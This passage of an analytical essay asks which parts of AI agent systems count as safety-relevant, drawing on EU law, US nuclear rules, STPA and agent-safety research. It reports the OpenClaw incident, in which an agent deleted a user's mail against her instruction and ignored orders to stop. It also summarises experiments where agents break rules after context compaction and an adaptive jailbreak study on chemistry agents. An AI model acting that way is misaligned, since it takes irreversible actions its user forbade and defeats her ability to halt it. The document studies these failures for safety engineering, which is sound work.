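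| Lane assistance in a vehicle | A better experience for the driver | The vehicle steers into a collision | Yes, by failure |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | Recommending music | No danger | No |

The combustion optimiser and the heating scheduler have the same purpose, so a test of purpose alone could not distinguish them. The optimiser's status depends on the rest of the appliance too. If an independent device reliably cut off the gas whenever combustion became dangerous, the manufacturer could argue that a fault in the optimiser would no longer endanger anyone. IEC 61508 gives manufacturers a similar incentive to keep safety systems independent, since only then can they leave an ordinary control system without designating it as safety-related.

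Many people would say that obstacle detection in a lift door protects passengers, which would make it a safety component by purpose. The Commission accepts that the provider may give its purpose as efficient operation, but still classifies it as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. A provider therefore gains little by describing a safeguard as an efficiency feature, provided someone examines how the lift can fail.

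The draft defines failure broadly, to include wrong outputs, loss of function, gradual drift in performance and late responses, whether caused by a programming error or an unexpected input. Endangerment means "an increase in hazard", for example when a system keeps a product in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and it excludes reputational damage, purely financial loss and inconvenience. Even under this broad definition, calling something a failure presupposes some standard for what the component should do.

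The Commission expects most AI in thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to fall outside the definition, because a fault would probably cause only discomfort or poor performance. But it warns that smart door locks, thermostats and child locks can qualify, depending on their design and on how people, especially children, can be expected to use them.

The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after lawmakers had agreed on the amendment but before it became law. The draft quotes the old definition but explains "safety function" in almost the same words as the new definition. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

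### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 has its own definition of "safety component", and it joins its conditions with "and". A component must meet all of these:

- Someone designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its maker places it on the market separately from the machine.
- Its failure endangers the safety of persons.
- The machine can function without it, or with a normal component in its place.

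The last condition separates safeguards from parts the machine needs in order to work. If someone removes a light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes near, the press still works, so the light curtain meets the condition. IEC counts the motor in its blade machine as part of the safety-related system, but the motor doesn't meet the condition because the blade can't spin without it. The gas appliance's combustion optimiser would fail the first condition, since its maker wanted to save energy. In the inbox agent, the gate meets the last condition but the model doesn't.

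The Machinery Regulation treats safety components as products that a company can sell separately, so its definition determines which of these products the regulation covers. The AI Act's definition instead identifies which AI systems inside a product could hurt people. The European Commission therefore describes the AI Act's definition as autonomous, which means that a component's status under a product law doesn't settle its status under the AI Act.

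VDMA proposed adding the last condition to the AI Act to bring the definitions closer together. The condition would have narrowed only the purpose test. A vision system that both guides a robot and stops it near people would have failed that test, because the robot needs it to work. But it would still have qualified as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. Lawmakers did not adopt the addition.

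The European Parliament and Council did accept another of the industry's demands, which was to move machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must therefore add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The articles that still apply directly include Article 6(1) but not the new paragraphs 6(1a) and 6(1b). The exclusion of efficiency tools in Article 6(1a) probably covers machinery anyway, because that paragraph states that it applies for the purposes of the whole regulation, but the drafting is open to dispute.

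### The case for narrowing the definition

Industry groups' objections were mainly about cost and legal uncertainty. *Verschlankung des AI Acts* ("Streamlining the AI Act", 2025), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, criticizes Article 6(1) and Section A of Annex I as unclear and inconsistent. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a related argument from the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. The argument is that makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment already have to follow strict safety laws, so extra requirements for AI could add paperwork without adding much protection.

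The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this in recital 7. They wrote that the old definition didn't let providers determine whether a system qualified, and that it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. A firm that can't tell whether its heating scheduler is a safety component may pay for an assessment it doesn't need, or leave the feature out. The Commission's examples of the scheduler and the toy show that the question can be answered, but a company would have had to guess the answer before the examples were published.

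Duplication is a weaker reason to change the definition. If two laws require the same test, lawmakers can let a company test once and use the result for both, without changing which components the definition covers. The AI Act already allowed companies to combine some of the work. VDMA preferred moving machinery out of the main regime to adjusting the details, and warned that a halfway solution might create more confusion than the original text.

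### The objections

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network and several other organisations, objects that the new wording leaves room to argue over what counts as "non-safety". Providers could present a system that affects workers or users as an optimisation tool, even if its failure would have serious consequences. EDRi calls the test based on failure an important safeguard but thinks the law's scope becomes less predictable the more it depends on how providers describe their systems.

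The trade union federation industriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers, raised a similar worry in its letter *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). It warned that narrowing the definition could in effect deregulate AI that directly affects workers' safety. The federation sent the letter on 6 May 2026, a day before the negotiators reached their deal.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI is meant to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise him, and the driver has to brake himself. Nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, warn that narrowing the high-risk category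 any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

The enacted definition still covers this brake by both routes, because its purpose is to prevent collisions and its failure could kill someone. The forklift better illustrates their main complaint, that machinery was removed from the directly applicable rules. A component can count as a safety component and still carry no AI-specific duties until the replacement rules apply.

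EDRi's objection applies more strongly to how companies will use the definition than to its text. Under Article 6(1b), a provider can't avoid automatic high-risk duties by calling a dangerous system an efficiency tool. The European Parliament likewise describes the change as exempting functions that assist users or optimise performance only if their failure poses no health or safety risk. But the provider is usually the first to classify its own system. A company that thinks of its product as an optimiser may never analyse how it could fail, and an outsider without access to the architecture can't easily do that analysis. The inbox agent's developer could make the same mistake with the compactor in good faith.

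No one will have much evidence about this for some time. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products apply only from 2 August 2028. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in education or policing, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by then.

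### "Safety-related" in American nuclear plants

The European test puts a single label on each component, so a useless safeguard and a dangerous efficiency tool receive the same one. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, records a part's design status separately from its importance to risk.

It started with a definition close to the design-purpose account. Under section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.2), equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep working during and after design basis events, the accidents that the plant's design must be able to withstand. The equipment must help to do one of three things:

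- keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact
- shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down
- prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the plant to serious doses of radiation

Equipment can be "relied on" for safety even if it was built mainly for another purpose. A pump that circulates water every day is safety-related if the accident analysis also depends on it. A relief valve that has rusted shut is still safety-related, because the analysis depends on its opening. The definition therefore includes broken safeguards, as the design-purpose account does, but excludes ordinary equipment that could disable them.

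Another rule, 10 CFR 54.4(a)(2), covers much of that equipment when a plant applies to extend its operating licence. It requires the review to include non-safety-related equipment whose failure could prevent a safety function. For example, an ordinary water pipe might run above the electrical cabinets for an emergency pump. The pipe has no safety purpose, but a leak could short out the cabinets, so the plant's owner must show that it will manage the pipe's ageing.

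This rule is narrower than the European failure route. The pipe qualifies because it could defeat a listed safety function, and the potential to contribute to harm would not be enough. By analogy, the inbox agent's compactor would qualify if the team relied on the standing instruction, because a bad summary removes that instruction. It would also qualify if the gate read the summarised history. But the rule would exclude the compactor if the team relied only on a gate that worked independently of it.

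The NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, also covers that case. It includes ordinary equipment whose failure could cause an emergency shutdown or set off a safety-related system, even if the failure doesn't damage a safeguard. Such equipment is included because every extra demand on a safeguard is another chance for it to fail. A compactor that drops instructions likewise places extra demands on an independent gate.

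### Four boxes

In 2004 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.69, which lets plants classify equipment by whether it is safety-related under the old definition and whether it performs a safety-significant function. A function is safety-significant if its loss could have a significant adverse effect on risk, safety margins or defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The two tests together give four "risk-informed safety classes" (RISC). If the hazard is a single unconfirmed deletion, the inbox agent's parts fit these classes as follows.

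| Box | Safety-related? | Safety-significant? | Treatment in a nuclear plant | Inbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | The full special requirements stay in force | Approval gate |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | The owner must ensure that it performs as the risk analysis assumes | Compactor, model |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Many special requirements lapse, but the owner needs reasonable confidence that it still works | Monitor |
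| RISC-4 | No | No | Ordinary industrial practice | Display formatter |

Both tests agree on the approval gate and the display formatter, but they disagree on the compactor and the monitor. The rule adds duties for the compactor. It removes some for the monitor, such as the strict quality-assurance programme for nuclear parts, but the monitor's owner must still keep it working.

To decide what is significant, plants use the importance measures that also ranked the inbox agent's parts. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, set the usual thresholds in its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the NRC endorsed with some conditions. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant boxes if it exceeds any one of these:

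- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, so that its failure plays a part in more than 0.5% of the risk
- a risk achievement worth of 2, so that its certain failure would more than double the risk
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which several similar components fail together

With the invented figures from the earlier example, the compactor, the model and the gate exceed the first two thresholds, and the monitor exceeds neither.

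Each measure identifies parts that the other misses. A pump may have a low Fussell-Vesely score only because strict maintenance keeps it reliable, so relaxing the maintenance because of that score would remove the reason for the low score. A broken monitor has a risk achievement worth of only 1, but its Fussell-Vesely importance is high if a working monitor would have prevented most of the harm and the analysts know that it is broken.

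But both measures are ratios, so the list doesn't get shorter as the plant gets safer. To decide whether a part is worth examining at all, a team would also need an absolute limit.

A panel with experts in risk analysis, operations and engineering reviews the calculated results and can put a component in a higher box for reasons the calculation leaves out. For the inbox agent, such a panel could well decide that the monitor belongs in RISC-1 as a further layer of protection. Plant operators must also categorise whole systems, not just the components whose requirements they would like to relax, and must review the results periodically as the plant and its operating experience change.

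The rule also covers parts that matter only together. The owner must show that relaxing the treatment of all the RISC-3 equipment would increase the risk only slightly. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends testing this by multiplying all the equipment's failure rates by a factor such as three. The same test would have revealed the combined risk from the 100 minor parts in the earlier example, each of which added 0.0001 to the probability of an unconfirmed deletion. If they all failed three times as often, they would add another 0.02 to that probability, more than the agent's original total risk of about 0.015.

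### How often the tests disagree

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant in Texas, tried this kind of sorting before the rule existed. In 2001 the NRC exempted the plant from some of the special requirements for low-significance equipment, and the NRC drew on that experience when it wrote 10 CFR 50.69. In 2014 Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, became the first to receive approval under the rule.

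Most of the safety-related components that the South Texas plant sorted had low significance for risk, while only a small share of the other components were significant. The two tests therefore disagreed often, mostly because the old definition had included parts that made little difference to risk.

This is partly because of how plants count components. A safety system can have hundreds of small valves, drains and instruments, and each gets the system's label even if its own failure would change very little. Redundancy also lowers the scores, because if any one of three pumps can cool the reactor, losing one may barely change the risk.

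An agent system may well show the opposite pattern. American nuclear plants had decades of accident analysis behind their safety-related lists before anyone compared those lists with risk calculations, and designers had added back-ups wherever the analysis called for them. The inbox agent has only one gate and no comparable history of analysis. With the example's figures, one part falls in RISC-3 (labelled safety-related but of low safety significance) and two fall in RISC-2 (significant for safety but not labelled safety-related).

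## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

On the system-level view, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, so no fixed list of safety-relevant parts exists. The view therefore rejects the approach of NASA's criteria, the EU's AI Act and the American nuclear rules, which all label parts one at a time. It draws mainly on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that nobody can tell whether a nuclear plant is safe by examining a single valve. An engineer can measure how often the valve sticks, but the consequences of a stuck valve depend on the rest of the plant.

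### Accidents without a failed part

Leveson separates reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but she argues that parts can all meet their specifications and still cause an accident together. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the surface, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software probably registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its requirements.

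The inbox agent could lose mail in the same way. Suppose the compactor's specification calls for a summary of at most 500 words that includes every pending action. The compactor produces a summary that meets this specification, listing the messages to delete but omitting the instruction "do not delete until I confirm". The model's job is to carry out the pending actions in its context, so it moves the messages to a folder and empties the folder. The gate's specification covers the delete command but not emptying folders. The mail is lost even though no component failed.

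A system can also be safe with an unreliable part, as when an independent gate stops every deletion that a careless compactor lets through.

### STPA on the inbox agent

Leveson treats safety as a matter of control instead of looking for failures. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), models a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes each controller as sending control actions to the process below it and receiving feedback in return.

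The analysis starts from losses, the outcomes that someone with a stake in the system wants to avoid. For the inbox agent, one loss is the disappearance of mail the user wanted to keep. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the agent has deleted a message without confirmation, which leads to a loss if the message mattered and the mail provider keeps no copy.

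The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the agent must not delete a message without the user's confirmation. A second-level constraint covers what must happen if the agent deletes one anyway. If the provider keeps deleted messages for thirty days, someone has to discover the deletion within that time. The monitor helps meet this constraint by reporting the deletion after it happens.

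The next step is to draw the control structure.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it relies on | Parts that carry the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Confirms or refuses deletions | The list of proposed deletions, reports of suspicious actions | Display formatter, monitor |
| Model | Proposes moves and deletions | The context | Email tool, compactor |
| Approval gate | Blocks or releases deletions | The user's confirmations | Session history, or the compactor's summary of it |

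The analysis now includes the display formatter. Suppose it cuts off long lists after 20 rows, and the user approves 150 deletions after seeing only 20. She loses mail she wanted to keep, so the analyst would add a second hazard, that the agent deletes a message the user never saw. An analyst who started from unconfirmed deletions alone could easily have missed this hazard, because the user confirmed all 150 and the formatter has no bearing on unconfirmed deletions.

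Third, the analyst goes through each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the delete command |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | The model deletes a message the user hasn't confirmed |
| Not given when it is needed | The model leaves confirmed junk in place until the full mailbox rejects new mail |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The model deletes a message while the user is still reading the request to confirm |
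| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model keeps deleting after the user has said stop |

The last step is to write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Many of them involve a flawed process model, where the controller has a wrong picture of what it controls. The inbox agent's model gets its picture from the context, and compaction can keep the list of messages to delete but drop the condition attached to it. In another scenario, the user says "yes" to deleting one message, and the summary records that she approved deleting them all. A correct command can also be carried out incorrectly, for example if the email tool deletes the wrong message.

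Each scenario leads to a constraint on some part. The compactor must copy standing instructions word for word, the gate must read the user's original reply and not a summary, and the email tool must offer no way to bypass the gate when deleting mail.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists scenarios for an agent that flags conversations for screening. In one, the agent learns that flagging every use of a certain term, as instructed, would produce more false alarms than reviewers can screen. The instruction is clear and the agent understands it. The problem depends partly on the reviewers' capacity, so testing the agent without them wouldn't reveal it.

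*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The tool's controllers include the model, a layer of validators, an export gate and the on-call engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while validation errors are still unresolved. This can happen even if the validators work perfectly and find the errors.

The closest match to the inbox agent is the example of a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Its three tools list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, she agrees, and it emails her colleagues an explanation that names the appointment. Listing events, changing one and sending an email are harmless in themselves.

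Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss that corresponds to each value. The user values privacy, so notification emails must leave out private details unless she authorises them. Her colleagues value prompt notice, so the agent must tell everyone when it moves a meeting. Doshi and colleagues then turn these requirements into rules that software can check on each tool call. The software blocks some calls, requires others, allows some without asking, and refers some to the user.

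Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by writing a formal model of the agent and having a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people when the rules were in place. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, though. If a tool's supplier marks a private event title as public, the rule will let it through. So although Doshi and colleagues begin with the whole system, their approach relies heavily on the software that intercepts tool calls and the labels that suppliers provide.

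### The same scaffold with different models

If safety depends on interactions, a scaffold that makes one model safer could make another less safe. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models as they stood in February 2026. Each model answered benchmark questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and when to refuse a request. This is a wider sense of safety than the engineering one. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

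- **ReAct:** the model reasons in a loop and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. The ReAct and multi-agent setups each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, which counts as equivalent under Gringras's preregistered 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

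These averages conceal large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made almost no difference overall, but it moved individual models in opposite directions. (Gemini 3 Pro is missing because a different version had answered its questions.)

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
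| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Suppose someone wanted to give each model and each scaffold its own safety score and add the two. In symbols, the score *Y* for model *m* in scaffold *s* would be

*Y*(*m*, *s*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*s*).

A change of scaffold would then change every model's score by the same amount. The changes for Opus and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points, so no choice of *a* and *b* fits closely. A developer who chose Opus over Llama 4 for its 38-point lead would see only a 2.4-point lead inside the map-reduce scaffold.

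### A change in the question

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from a change in question format. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the model usually leaves out the answer options when it splits a question into sub-questions. Gringras recorded the inputs to 150 of these splitting steps, and half contained answer options. At each position among the later calls, at most five inputs included them. Those calls were answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to the original options.

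Question format alone affects scores a good deal. In a separate experiment on 220 matched questions, models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias when the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. On a general knowledge test they scored 9.2 points lower. Because a program can check a multiple-choice answer but a language model has to judge an open-ended one, these gaps reflect the method of measurement as well as the models' behaviour.

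Gringras then put the options back into every sub-question for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce after the options were restored. The change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the five models tested, and none of it in Llama 4. The new prompts were also longer and included an instruction to consider the options, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of format.

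This result supports the system-level view less than the sycophancy figures do. The splitting step drops text that later steps need, much as the inbox agent's compactor does, and an experimenter found this by changing only that step. The benefit varied by model, but the change was clearly worth making for four models.

A safeguard can interact badly with a model too. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold looks for biased answers, among other faults. With the critic, the models did slightly better on bias questions where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. On questions where the passage does give the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how insistently the instructions warned about bias. Compared with direct answers, the most insistent version lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for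 Opus and 22 points for Mistral. A team would have missed this if it had judged the critic by its purpose alone or tested it only with Opus.

### Scientific agents and harmful requests

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) made a similar comparison in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, using scientific agents that other researchers had built. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside each of five agents. They made the requests directly, reworded them in two ways, and used an adaptive attack that revises a request based on the model's earlier replies.

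Some agents complied with many more of the direct requests than their base models did, while others hardly differed. When the requests were reworded, some agents complied more than their base models and others less. Under the adaptive attack, nearly every combination of agent and model complied more than the model alone, often by a wide margin, though one agent made one of the models less compliant. Scientific skill didn't explain the pattern, since compliance rose with one agent that improved a model's score on a science test and with another that lowered it.

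Lee and colleagues then switched off parts of the agents to find which was responsible. With one agent and one model, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54% of the 50 requests, compared with 2% for the model alone. The agent's rate was 52% without external tools and 56% without memory, a change of one request in each case. A second agent became slightly more compliant without its tools when built on one model and slightly less compliant when built on another. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tests don't identify the cause.

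Three explanations fit the numbers equally well. There may be no responsible part, as a defender of the system-level view could say. The cause could also be something nobody switched off, such as the agents' instructions or their repeated calls to the model. Or several parts could each be enough to weaken the model's refusals, so that removing any one changes nothing, as with the two perfect gates. Removing parts in groups could distinguish these cases, but some parts are hard to remove. One of the agents uses its code interpreter to produce its final answer, so the interpreter had to stay on when the other tools were off. Researchers have isolated a responsible part elsewhere, including in an experiment on compactors.

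### Which agent and which step?

Another line of research starts from runs that have already failed and tries to find the error responsible. The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts labelled each run with its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Δᵢ is 1 when correcting step *i* would rescue the run and 0 otherwise, the decisive step is

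*i*\* = min{*i* : Δᵢ = 1}.

This is a causal-role test applied to steps instead of parts. When several corrections would have worked, the test still gives a single answer, which is always the earliest correction.

The newest results come from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method traces how information passed from step to step, looks for loops in which the agents made no progress, and selects up to four candidate errors. A language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

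| Type of agent team | Right agent | Right step | Best earlier result for the step | Random guess for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand (58 runs) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 29.3% | 4.2% |
| Generated by an algorithm (126 runs) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 19.1% |

The method usually finds the right agent, but in hand-designed teams it misses the right step two-thirds of the time. Liao and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also tried three open-weight models, which did no better, but newer models may.

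The low scores could also mean that many failures have no single decisive step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped to cause a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some disagreements were about strategy. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another thinks that writing code first was fine, they will blame different steps. Attributing a failure therefore requires a standard for what the agents should have done, as does identifying a malfunction. But the experts' disagreement doesn't show that the facts are indeterminate, since none of them could rerun the agents to check.

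Other researchers have produced labels by experiment. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the agents continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the team kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, which left 12,326 runs with a known cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that let a judge guess the answer without working out what went wrong. And because every run has one inserted error, the benchmark can't show how often ordinary failures have a single cause.

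*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs as evidence that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. This would support the system-level view, but it rests on labels that people or models assigned after reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such labels can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They note that the same analysis often found one of its failure types in successful runs too.

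They propose freezing an agent partway through a run, changing only the history it sees, and letting it continue. For the inbox agent, a tester could save the state just after compaction and resume from it many times with the standing instruction in the summary and many times without it. A difference in deletions would be due to the missing instruction.

Holding everything else constant is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing only the copies would have missed this problem. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

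### What the argument from interaction supports

The case for the system-level view can be put as an argument:

1. How much a part contributes to harm depends on the other parts and on the setting.
2. So nobody can measure a part's contribution by testing it alone.
3. So no list of safety-relevant parts holds for every system.

The scaffold experiments support the first step well, and the other two follow from it. Together, the three steps rule out any scheme that gives each part a fixed score and adds the scores.

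But the argument doesn't rule out a list of safety-relevant parts for one particular system. The causal-role account already classifies parts relative to a stated hazard and architecture. It can also count a part as safety-relevant when that part meets its specification. The compactor that produced an acceptable 500-word summary would qualify, as long as that summary is compared with one that keeps the instruction.

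A team can change how the parts of a system interact only by changing at least one of the parts. Someone could defend the stronger conclusion that, even within one system, the harm belongs to the combination and to no part of it, but this gives an engineer no particular part to fix. After the inbox agent empties the folder, the team can change the compactor, the gate or the email tool. It has to decide which, perhaps by considering which change would block the most scenarios.

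A team that tests only whole systems also has to decide which parts are safety-relevant. If each of the inbox agent's eight parts came in three versions, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible systems. The team can test the one it releases, but it still needs to know which later changes require a new test. Lee and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating safety tests whenever the base model, the instructions, the tools or the orchestration changes, which amounts to listing those parts as safety-relevant.

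STPA also produces a list, because it assigns constraints to controllers and to whatever carries their commands and feedback. The list can include people, and its entries are more specific than the names of parts. For example, a developer would know what to test from "the compactor must copy standing instructions word for word", but not from "the compactor is safety-relevant". Adopting that constraint would also make the compactor safety-relevant under the design-purpose account.

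STPA does not produce a ranking, because it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. A team with forty constraints and time to test only ten would still need something like the importance measures to choose among them.

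## Parts built for efficiency that cause harm

The inbox agent and its compactor are invented, but in February 2026 a real agent deleted its user's mail, and she blamed compaction.

### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. In posts reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026), she said she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting mail. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent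 deleted hundreds of messages.

Yue says the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her. It fits what compactors do in experiments, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop. By her account, the deletions began after compaction and she gave those orders later still, so the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why the agent ignored them. Yue also wrote that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

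### Deletions before and after compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and could delete messages without passing an approval gate. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, a compactor with OpenClaw's prompt replaced it with a summary. A script then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion. Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

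The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The summary still included the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of them (8%). It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%).

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to go wrong. A second set of runs, which resumed from the same summaries and mailbox but repeated the rule in the first new message, is more convincing. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains more than half of the 30. The other 13 may reflect a second kind of damage from compaction. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotions and spam, and repeating a rule may not undo that. The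 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests.

The same researchers then inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and found that on average 17% survived compaction. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints, while the other compactors kept about 6%, and two of those were crude methods that keep only recent turns or selected words. GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the kind of session. Retention was higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% for some compactors at 10,000 tokens.

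Removing the compactor would solve only part of the problem, because rules also become less effective in long contexts. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions about what to do next in the tool-using sessions. It chose the compliant option 46% of the time without the rule, 65% with the rule in the full history, and about 98% with it right after a summary.

### Swapping the summariser

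In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models from different developers followed workplace rules. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work followed, then a request to do what the rule forbade, and a program checked the agent's tool call. Chen ran 1,323 episodes, split evenly across seven conditions. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

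The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped the rule. These figures include episodes in which Chen added text to make the summary more likely to drop the rule. They also show only a correlation, since some tasks might make a rule both easier to drop and easier to break. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length is an unlikely cause in Chen's short sessions, but it could still matter in histories of 100,000 tokens.

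In many agents, one model both writes the summary and acts on it. A model might have a good record because it writes careful summaries, or because it acts cautiously whatever the summary contains. To separate these explanations, Chen had each of three models write summaries for itself and the other two. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

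| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

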